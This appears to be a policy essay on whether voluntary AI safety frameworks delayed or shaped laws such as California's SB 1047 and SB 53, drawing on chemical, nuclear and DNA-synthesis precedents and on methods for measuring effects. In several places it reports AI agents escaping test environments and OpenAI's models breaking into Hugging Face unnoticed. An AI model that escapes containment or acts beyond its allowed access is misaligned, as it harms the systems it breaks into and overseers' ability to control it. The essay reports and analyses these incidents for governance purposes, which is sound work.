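SB 1047 was much stricter than the law that replaced it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off the models they controlled. The bill would also have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

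The bill's opponents did cite voluntary action. In August 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that many of its members had signed the White House's voluntary commitments because they wanted a national approach. OpenAI, which had publicly advocated licences for the most powerful models in 2023, mentioned the same commitments in its letter against the bill, alongside President Biden's executive order and several international agreements. In September, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) published a coalition's request for a veto, in which the coalition wrote that many of its members had supported the White House commitments.

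These passages concern the White House promises, which predate the first safety framework. The opponents also used the promises mainly to argue that the federal government, rather than California, should deal with AI. That alternative disappeared when President Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months after the veto.

The coalition's letter contains a better example of how voluntary action can delay law. The coalition said it would support California adopting something similar to the federal measures "by way of an Executive Order or bill next year". Senator Wiener brought a milder bill the following year, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that it became weaker still after technology companies lobbied. A company gives up little by promising to accept a reasonable law later if it can still object to the law when it comes.

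Supporters of SB 1047 used voluntary promises too. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Wiener, 2024), Wiener cited OpenAI's repeated commitments as evidence that the bill's central demands were reasonable. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted current and former OpenAI employees who complained that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about AI's risks, and it presented the bill as a way to strengthen those obligations. The legislature passed the bill, so it evidently did not think voluntary action was enough.

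Newsom's decision is harder to explain. He objected that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Critics of frameworks have the same worry about voluntary promises, but Newsom's concern was with the law. Early in his veto message (Governor of California, 2024), he also pointed out that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was considering the industry's future.

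Opponents had given him many other reasons. NetChoice (2024), another trade association, published a joint letter whose signatories complained that the bill regulated how companies develop models instead of how people misuse them. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently done in Europe. The bill was also unusually demanding. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

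The episode therefore confirms that companies cite voluntary commitments when arguing against binding rules, but it gives little reason to think the veto depended on those commitments. Newsom could have vetoed the bill on the other grounds alone.

### What happened to compulsory outside audits

Anthropic and other developers were already letting outsiders test some of their models when states began to consider making such checks compulsory. If voluntary practice crowds out law, legislators should have been tempted to leave this to the companies. CSIS followed the requirement through five state bills:

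| Bill | What happened to the requirement | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote | Law; developers disclose whether they use outside assessors |
| New York RAISE Act | It was in the first version, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition | Law; disclosure only |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Disclosure only | Not yet passed |
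| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators kept it | Approved, with a duty to use outside evaluators |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Included | At an early stage |

Legislators in California and New York considered imposing a duty on companies, but replaced it with a requirement that each company report what it chooses to do. This looks like crowding out, but they would have reached the same compromise if they had given in to industry pressure. CSIS points to industry opposition, and Winshell to lobbying. An industry could fight an expensive audit even if it had no voluntary programme to offer instead.

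Illinois is the most useful comparison because legislators there kept the audit requirement even though the same leading companies had the same frameworks. Frameworks may have made it easier to drop audits, but they did not make dropping them inevitable.

It is also uncertain how much safety California and New York lost. CSIS warns that the duties and penalties Illinois imposes on evaluators could discourage independent researchers, who are still few, from doing evaluations. A legislature that requires audits before there are enough competent auditors may get poor ones.

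California has since begun to address that shortage. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Neither law appears to require regular audits of every large developer, since the state listed mandatory outside oversight among its new proposals that November.

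### Whether SB 53 locked in a low standard

Legislators in New York and Massachusetts moved their bills closer to California's modest law. If CSIS is right about this "lock-in effect", California's law held back stronger ones in both states. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revived SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

Two bills are weak evidence that frameworks hold back stronger law. The same companies lobbied in several states, so New York's legislators might have weakened their bill in the same way even if California had passed no law. And Illinois kept its audit requirement.

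The template would be harder to replace if Congress adopted it and barred states from going further. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. Besides lacking a minimum standard, the act provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and a developer that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use doesn't have to reduce it. California can fix such gaps fairly easily because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but Congress may take years to update a law even when most members agree on the need.

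Federal politicians have tried several times to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered banning them for ten years but dropped the idea. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. CSIS found that the draft's section on frontier AI used the same main requirements as the state bills, added independent verification organisations like those Virginia and Connecticut had recently established, and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. By passing it, Congress could have made California's modest standard the most that any state could require during that period.

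By early December the main proposals had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three of them, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If SB 53 had fixed the limits of what American politicians would consider, proposals like the last two would probably not have appeared so soon.

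### Why proposals became stricter in 2026

California is now considering measures that it rejected two years ago. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, presents recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. CSIS had reported that summer that shutdown rules had little support.

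Some developers also wanted stronger rules. In August, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). At the end of November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would let the government block risky training. Both companies may have been trying to shape laws they expected anyway, but they were no longer asking legislators to rely on voluntary action.

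OpenAI's framework cannot by itself explain why the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but later asked California to strengthen SB 53, because it had a framework both times. The break-in at Hugging Face had become public a month before OpenAI made that request. The Governor of California gave similar reasons for the November recommendations, citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and companies' efforts to have AI build new AI.

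Incidents and capabilities are hard to separate as causes, because a model must be able to hack before it can break out by hacking. In April, a new capability in Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials without an accident, but the federal scheme that followed was voluntary. California and members of Congress proposed compulsory controls after the summer's break-ins. An election, a new study or pressure from AI companies' own employees may have contributed, but incidents involving increasingly capable models are the most likely main cause.

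Company frameworks probably affected the content of the new proposals more than their timing. Companies had already tried outside testing and safeguards tied to a model's abilities, so both ideas were familiar by 2026. Politicians could also attack the voluntary approach, as Newsom did when he accused Trump of leaving regulation to the companies and "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse".

In the experiments on environmental programmes, participants learned that companies were acting voluntarily but did not see those efforts fail. Voluntary action may reassure officials only until something goes visibly wrong. If so, its main drawback is that it delays stronger law. Shutdown rules in California have been delayed by just over two years so far. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will have to decide whether to adopt the November recommendations.

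How much that delay mattered depends on what the earlier law would have done. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing, as Reuters reported, the ability to shut down a model would not have helped in the first days of the Hugging Face attack. California might have learned of the break-in sooner under the 72-hour rule, if the break-in met the bill's definition of an incident.

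## What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

Nobody can observe how California's 2024 debate would have gone without company frameworks. The oldest framework is only three years old, but other dangerous industries have run voluntary programmes for decades. In the chemical industry, many companies did not join the programme, so researchers can compare them with those that did.

### Responsible Care and pollution

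In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster also damaged American chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code of conduct named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

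The codes listed more than 100 management practices. Like most AI frameworks, they specified procedures but let each company choose its own targets. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but ten years later it had not expelled any.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of a voluntary programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

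Companies that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was not statistically significant after accounting for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to those companies. If so, it had an indirect benefit that a study of its members alone would have missed.

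Comparing members with non-members can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects to have trouble cutting its emissions may join for the advice or the publicity, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this partly by using information about a company's other plants. For example, pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead a company to join, but it is unlikely to change how much the company's Louisiana plant pollutes.

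After this correction, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Average pollution was falling by 4 per cent a year at the time. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they measured pollution relative to plant size and found no average effect, though some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent. The size of any harm is therefore uncertain, but neither pair of researchers found that members cut pollution faster than non-members.

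### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got the opposite result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted accidents that killed somebody or put at least three people in hospital, and found 304 in 23,780 plant-years of data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

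That figure depends on a correction for which companies joined. Without it, members had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12). The correction uses how much of a company's pollution already fell under strict federal air rules. A company that had to cut those pollutants anyway could join at little extra cost. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the air rules did not affect accidents directly.

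Their calculation implies that without the programme, members would have had accidents almost four times as often as non-members. This seems high even if members ran more dangerous plants, and the result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 per cent level. When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but perhaps far fewer than the main estimate suggests.

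Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between accidents and pollution by how reducing each affects a company's costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by focusing more on safety, and workers have good reason to cooperate. Fewer accidents also mean cheaper insurance and fewer lawsuits. Cutting toxic emissions often requires new equipment, and a company gains little from reducing those that are legal. On this account, a voluntary programme helps companies make changes that are already profitable, but does much less when safety costs them money.

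### Outside audits with no measurable effect

King and Lenox suspected that members could neglect the codes because no informed outsider checked their compliance. In 2005 the association began to require that outside auditors certify members, which let researchers test whether such checks were enough.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

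The likely reason is that a company with an orderly management system could pass an audit even if its goals were modest. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress towards them. The auditors did not hold the company to any particular level of emissions. AI audits could fail in the same way if the auditors ask only whether a developer followed its own framework.

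These results also cast doubt on a more positive account of Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with helping the programme "achieve its promise". He gives sounder general advice, based on his finding that effective programmes can call on outside pressure or a threat of regulation, usually have impartial checks, and give members a way to revise the rules.

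Critics have also accused Responsible Care of displacing government regulation. The earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cites a study of once-confidential association documents, which concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it did not work for long. By 2002, according to the 2013 draft on certification, government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. The programme may still have delayed some of those rules, or made them easier to write.

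### The Toxics Release Inventory

To show that Responsible Care had not reduced pollution, researchers needed emissions data that companies were legally required to publish. Congress created this requirement, the Toxics Release Inventory, in 1986, after the Bhopal gas leak. Factories are required to report their releases but not to reduce them. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report on each listed chemical if it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of the chemical in a year, or uses 10,000 pounds in other ways.

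The economist James Hamilton estimated that when the first figures came out in 1989, the companies named in them lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Reported emissions then fell steeply, including the drop of nearly half that King and Lenox measured in the chemical industry.

Some of the reported fall was not real. Factories supply their own figures, many of them estimates. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the air had not always improved by as much as the reports suggested. The forms can also contain mistakes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of a plant whose output has fallen by a fifth, which should enter 0.8 as the ratio of this year's production to last year's but might enter 8 or 80.

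Federal air standards also contributed to the real reductions, because they required plants to install better controls for many of the same chemicals, whatever the neighbours or investors thought. It is therefore hard to say how much disclosure achieved by itself.

The inventory still has an advantage over anything AI developers publish. Its figures are in pounds, so a journalist can rank factories and see whether each is improving. Anthropic's risk reports use ratings such as "low" and "very low", and the company can revise the thresholds behind its judgements. Nobody could rank developers by risk from documents like these, even if every company published them.

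### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American utilities realised that one careless operator could ruin the business for all of them. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. Rees based *Hostages of Each Other*, his history of the institute, on well over 100 interviews. He describes the industry's earlier safety practices as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change.

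The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO's inspections worked at the time. A team of about 20 people examined each site every two years. Roughly a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. Each inspection took five or six weeks, including two at the plant. Inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant corrected its mistakes. The programme built skill across the industry because the borrowed staff took what they had learned back to their own employers.

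The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and read out the grades. An executive whose site had scored a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown. The utilities' shared insurer also saw the grades and charged well-rated sites less. The insurer would probably have stopped insuring a company that left INPO.

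The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Beginning in 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, other utilities took INPO's warnings seriously.

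INPO did all this without publishing plants' grades. Nuclear executives answered to rivals, an insurer and a regulator who knew far more than the public did, whereas supporters of AI frameworks often expect public embarrassment to keep companies honest. Secrecy probably made it easier for plant operators to be frank, but it also kept outsiders from checking INPO's work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised INPO for lax inspections at some plants and for depending on the industry's money.

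Nuclear safety did improve. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported around 2007 that plants had to activate their safety systems about a tenth as often as 22 years earlier, and that workers' radiation exposure had fallen to about a sixth of its 1985 level. But the NRC also said it had strengthened its own regulation after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies join a programme at about the same time.

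Nuclear operators also had a commercial reason to cooperate because, as with chemical accidents, much of what made the plants safer also saved money. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

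Newer reactor companies have less reason to see it that way, since many have yet to run a plant. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined even INPO's scheme for suppliers. In July, Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026) reported that TerraPower, which was not among the nine, had become a full member. Meanwhile, the NRC planned to cut its own inspections, and its chair justified the cuts by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed under a strict regulator, and the newcomers have not yet shown that they share it. This is a plausible case of self-regulation crowding out government oversight.

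### DNA synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA to order had a more direct influence on government rules. Customers send these companies a genetic sequence and receive the physical DNA, so a careless supplier could ship part of a dangerous virus. In November 2009 a group of large suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, published a common screening protocol. Members promised to compare each order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and to check each customer's identity.

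The US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance later the same month and a final version in October 2010. The department asked suppliers to make the same two checks, on the sequence and on the customer. The companies were less original than the timing suggests, because a federal advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government develop screening standards. Officials and companies worked on the problem in parallel, much as CSIS believes they did with AI frameworks. The companies probably contributed most by showing that a commercial supplier could afford to screen its orders.

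Making screening compulsory took much longer. The 2010 guidance and the stricter version that replaced it in 2023 were both voluntary, so suppliers that screened had to compete with others that could skip the expense. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote rules under which researchers with federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a similar condition on federal funding, enforced rather than resting on suppliers' own assurances.

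Nearly sixteen years after the companies published their protocol, no federal law required every DNA supplier to follow one. Only two years after the first AI safety framework appeared, California required AI developers to publish frameworks. The difference may be that the public worries about AI and hardly knows that DNA suppliers exist. Evidently, a good template leads to a law only if someone with power wants one.

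### Which conditions hold for AI developers

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who can find out what a company is doing and penalise it for failing to comply. Trade associations can seldom impose such sanctions, because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. AI developers face the same difficulty, as the September lawsuit over their calls for a slowdown shows.

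AI has some informed outsiders, but they are weaker than those in the nuclear industry. METR reviews Anthropic's evidence only when invited, and the EU's AI Office has strong legal powers but perhaps too few staff to use them well. No insurer could put a leading developer out of business for ignoring an inspector's advice.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more hopeful. It draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power and argues that voluntary efforts can reduce AI risks without burdening companies too heavily. The nuclear case gives limited support to this claim. The NRC's chair told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and a less intrusive INPO probably would not have achieved as much.

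A credible threat of law also matters, and companies can relax when it fades. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how American electric utilities fought off regulation of toxic coal ash and adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The same year, the Securities and Exchange Commission ended a voluntary programme that had let large investment banks assess their own risks, after some of them badly misjudged the housing market. AI developers faced only a weak threat of federal law in 2025, but the threat has grown since the break-ins of 2026, so they may now take their frameworks more seriously than the early record suggests.

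Nuclear utilities are a poor comparison for AI developers when it comes to competition. Rees thought INPO had succeeded partly because regulation reduced competition among utilities, so they could lend each other experts without losing customers. AI developers compete fiercely and their methods are trade secrets, so in this respect they are more like oil companies. The oil spill commission wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but warned that varied technology and fear of exposing secrets would make one harder to set up.

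Speed is another obstacle. INPO took about nine years to establish its authority, from its founding to the dismissals over Peach Bottom, and the designs of the reactors it inspected hardly changed in that time. An AI developer can release several generations of models in nine years, so by the time inspectors agree on good practice, the systems it applies to may no longer be in use.

Finally, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran could estimate an effect on accidents only because there were 304 accidents to study. No AI model has yet caused the kind of catastrophe that frameworks are meant to prevent, and there are too few developers to form a useful comparison group. Smaller failures, such as agents escaping from a test, are more common, and regulators could count them much as the nuclear industry counts emergency shutdowns.

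Developers have a commercial interest in preventing agents from escaping, since an escaped agent can damage its owner's systems and bring lawsuits. They gain much less from publishing embarrassing evidence or stopping customers from misusing a model. If AI companies behave like chemical companies, frameworks will do more to prevent escapes than to improve safeguards that mainly protect other people.

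## How the effects could be measured

The economists who studied Responsible Care could compare thousands of chemical plants, many of them outside the programme, using a federal record of what each one released. Researchers who study AI frameworks have only about a dozen companies and no similar record. They can still learn something about the frameworks' indirect effects, but mostly by examining one link in the causal chain at a time.

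### Why simple comparisons fail

As with Responsible Care, companies choose whether to take part, so a company may have both a framework and thorough tests because its managers were already worried. There are too few similar companies without frameworks for a comparison to show what difference the framework made.

Large events also affect every developer at once. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after the company's models broke into Hugging Face. A study that compared developers' lobbying before and after they revised their frameworks in 2026 would find a big change and could wrongly attribute it to the revisions.

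Researchers cannot measure the frameworks' effect on catastrophic risk by counting catastrophes. Suppose AI developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and frameworks cut that chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent. On average, the frameworks would prevent one catastrophe every thousand years. That reduction would be worthwhile, but researchers could not detect it in the data.

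In the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio and colleagues called the effectiveness of voluntary safety frameworks uncertain. Outsiders had seldom checked whether companies followed their frameworks, partly because most frameworks were recent, companies published little, and no standard outside audit existed. Bengio and colleagues also found little evidence on what stops companies from keeping their promises, and thought it too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and the EU's rules would affect companies' practices or the risks.

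Most of these gaps concern direct effects, which should be easier to measure than indirect ones. Frameworks might also lower risk indirectly by informing governments, but one finding suggests they had not yet done this well. More than two years after the first framework, policymakers still had limited access to information about how developers test their models and how well safeguards work.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* treats controlled experiments and relevant case studies as the best evidence that a framework works, and ranks expert opinion lower because experts may be biased. It also warns that scientific evidence will often not exist yet. Governments are unlikely to assign frameworks to developers at random, so case studies are the realistic choice.

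### Comparing dated texts

The cheapest method uses only public documents. A researcher collects every dated version of the company frameworks, the governments' commitments and a bill, splits them into separate provisions, and records where each provision first appears. This can help test the claim that frameworks gave legislators a text to copy. It can also show when a phrase from one company's framework later appears in another's.

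SB 53's rule on capability thresholds is one example of this comparison. In the summer of 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended the bill to require developers to include such thresholds in their safety protocols and in their reports on new models, and to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and what they had done about it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text that became law, still requires developers to describe their thresholds but no longer explicitly requires them to disclose when a model exceeds one. Instead, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Companies had used capability thresholds since 2023, so the dates are consistent with legislators having borrowed the idea from them.

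If a provision appears in a document from before September 2023, the frameworks cannot be its original source. Several provisions appear in the White House commitments of July 2023, and older risk management standards probably contain more. An odd phrase or a mistake that appears in two texts is good evidence of copying. A shared idea, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, is weak evidence because many people could think of it independently.

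CSIS lists bills built around published frameworks in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. But some of these states revised their bills to match California's, so the five provide much less evidence than five independent decisions would. Even conclusive proof of copying would show only that a framework influenced a bill's text, not that legislators would otherwise have passed nothing.

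### Tracing what each explanation should have left behind

Process tracing is a method for explaining a single event. The researcher lists rival explanations, works out what evidence each would have left if it were true, and looks for that evidence. A piece of evidence supports one explanation only to the extent that it would be less likely under the others.

For SB 53, the relevant papers include Senator Scott Wiener's announcement of July 2025 and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for the September hearing. At least four explanations deserve a test:

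| Explanation for the framework rule | Trace it should have left | Public record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice made the rule acceptable | Officials cite that practice when somebody calls the rule unworkable | The act's findings cite company frameworks as industry best practice |
| The governor's expert group persuaded legislators | New rules follow the group's report of June 2025 and match its advice | Wiener and the committee both credit the group |
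| The same experts advised companies and legislators | Those experts proposed the idea before companies adopted it | METR was consulting on it in 2023 |
| Lobbying cut the bill down to what companies already did | Rules disappear after objections, and those left cost companies little | The committee lists 13 ways in which legislators narrowed the bill to meet objections |

More than one of these explanations can be true. The expert group's report, by Bommasani and colleagues, drew on a broad range of evidence, including empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. Some of the evidence was companies' own statements about where their models stood under their frameworks, so the group may have passed some of the companies' influence on to the legislature. The group's advice is an alternative to the first explanation only if the group would have given the same advice without the frameworks.

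The mention of the frameworks in SB 53's findings may be only weak evidence that the law needed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the law needed the frameworks and that it did not. If it did, there was perhaps a 90 per cent chance that legislators would mention them. If it did not, there might still have been a 70 per cent chance, because a senator trying to make a new bill look modest after a veto might well have mentioned them anyway. The mention then raises the researcher's confidence only from 50 to 56 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)).

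The legislature had already passed the stricter SB 1047, so Governor Newsom's signature is the decision that most needs explaining. A memo advising him to sign because companies already had frameworks would be much better evidence than the findings. Suppose researchers have a 20 per cent chance of finding such a memo if the law depended on the frameworks and a 2 per cent chance if it did not. Finding one would raise their confidence that the law depended on the frameworks from 50 to 91 per cent, but failing to find one would lower it only to 45 per cent. Researchers should therefore look hard for such documents but treat their absence as weak evidence.

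### Interviewing drafters and company staff

Some of this evidence exists only in people's memories and private files, and for three of the routes, interviews are a good way to collect it. Interviewees can explain which documents they used to draft a bill, what they had read before making a decision as an official, or why they approved a testing team as a company manager. Interviewers should ask where an idea came from before mentioning frameworks, and should request emails and budget requests from the time. They should also interview people at companies without a framework, who may have built the same kind of team for other reasons.

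Witnesses have reasons to slant their answers. Legislators like to present a bill as moderate, and companies like to take credit for good laws. Many of the best-informed people have also moved to employers with an interest in the answers, though their knowledge is still valuable. Of the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that Ziosi helped write, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI and one works for the California office that receives the incident reports.

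Interviews are more convincing when people speak against their own interest. A lobbyist who fought SB 53 would be more convincing than the bill's sponsor in saying that the frameworks had ruined the argument that the rule was unworkable. Interviews are weakest on the counterfactual, because a drafter may remember accurately which text was copied but can only guess what would have happened without it.

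### Comparing companies before and after adoption

A researcher can also measure how much companies change when they adopt a framework and subtract the change at companies that adopted none. Suppose an adopter goes from testing for two dangers to testing for six, while a similar company without a framework goes from one to three. The adopter added four tests and the other company added two, so the estimated effect is two extra tests. This assumes that the adopter would also have added two without the framework.

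That assumption is hard to defend for AI developers, because the early adopters were also the companies whose models were improving fastest and whose founders worried most about risk. Many later adopters published their frameworks at about the same time, after promising to do so at the Seoul summit, so comparing dates does little to separate a framework's effect from everything else that happened in 2025.

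The method can also understate indirect effects, because if one company's framework pushes its rivals to test more, their improvement is subtracted from the estimate. In the example, the company without a framework might have added its two tests to keep up with the adopter. The framework would then have produced as many as six extra tests across both companies, but the calculation would give two. Such a study could miss the spread of norms entirely. Something similar may have happened with Responsible Care, where companies outside the programme improved faster.

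The comparison is most useful for building capacity within companies, especially if researchers measure the same things every year. Stelling and colleagues scored each company on each criterion, making 780 judgements in total, and gave a quotation and their reasons for each, so later researchers can score new versions of the frameworks the same way. They found that companies had already weakened some commitments when revising them. Companies often gave no clear justification or list of changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. These scores measure only promises, so researchers would also need records of what companies did.

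### Whether SB 53's thresholds allow a natural experiment

Economists often use a legal threshold as a natural experiment. If a rule applies only to companies with revenue above a certain figure, those just above and just below it should otherwise be very similar. A sudden difference in behaviour at that figure is probably due to the rule.

SB 53 has two such thresholds, one for computing and one for revenue. Any developer above the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Only developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. In principle, comparing developers on either side of the revenue threshold is a good way to test what compulsory frameworks achieve, since both groups have trained very large models.

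There are probably too few developers near the computing threshold. Few companies that earn less than $500 million a year can pay to train a model of that size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above the threshold, and projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. One company can produce several of these models, and the number above the threshold is weak evidence of how many are close to it.

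More companies will be near the computing threshold as training becomes cheaper. Epoch AI's central projection is that more than 200 models will exceed it by the start of 2030. But developers choose how much computing to use, and one that dislikes the law can stay just below the threshold. Developers on either side would then differ in their attitude to regulation, and a natural experiment is meant to remove that sort of difference. The thresholds may also change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend revisions.

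The bill's history allows a slightly better comparison. Late in the drafting, the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Developers with revenue between those amounts therefore escaped the heavier duties for reasons probably unrelated to their own safety records. If one of them grows past $500 million, researchers can see whether it waits to publish a framework until the year the law requires one. That would be an informative case study, but it could not replace a large sample.

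These comparisons could help show whether the legal duty in SB 53 changes developers' conduct, but not whether voluntary frameworks led to the law in the first place.

### Checking whether companies follow their frameworks

A framework that nobody follows can still give legislators something to copy, but it is unlikely to build much testing capacity. Outsiders therefore need to know whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that companies let an independent reviewer check this. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

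A compliance review is narrower than an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework itself is good. If a framework requires tests every six months, a compliance reviewer checks that the tests took place on time. An adequacy reviewer asks whether six months is often enough and whether the tests are sound. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly address adequacy.

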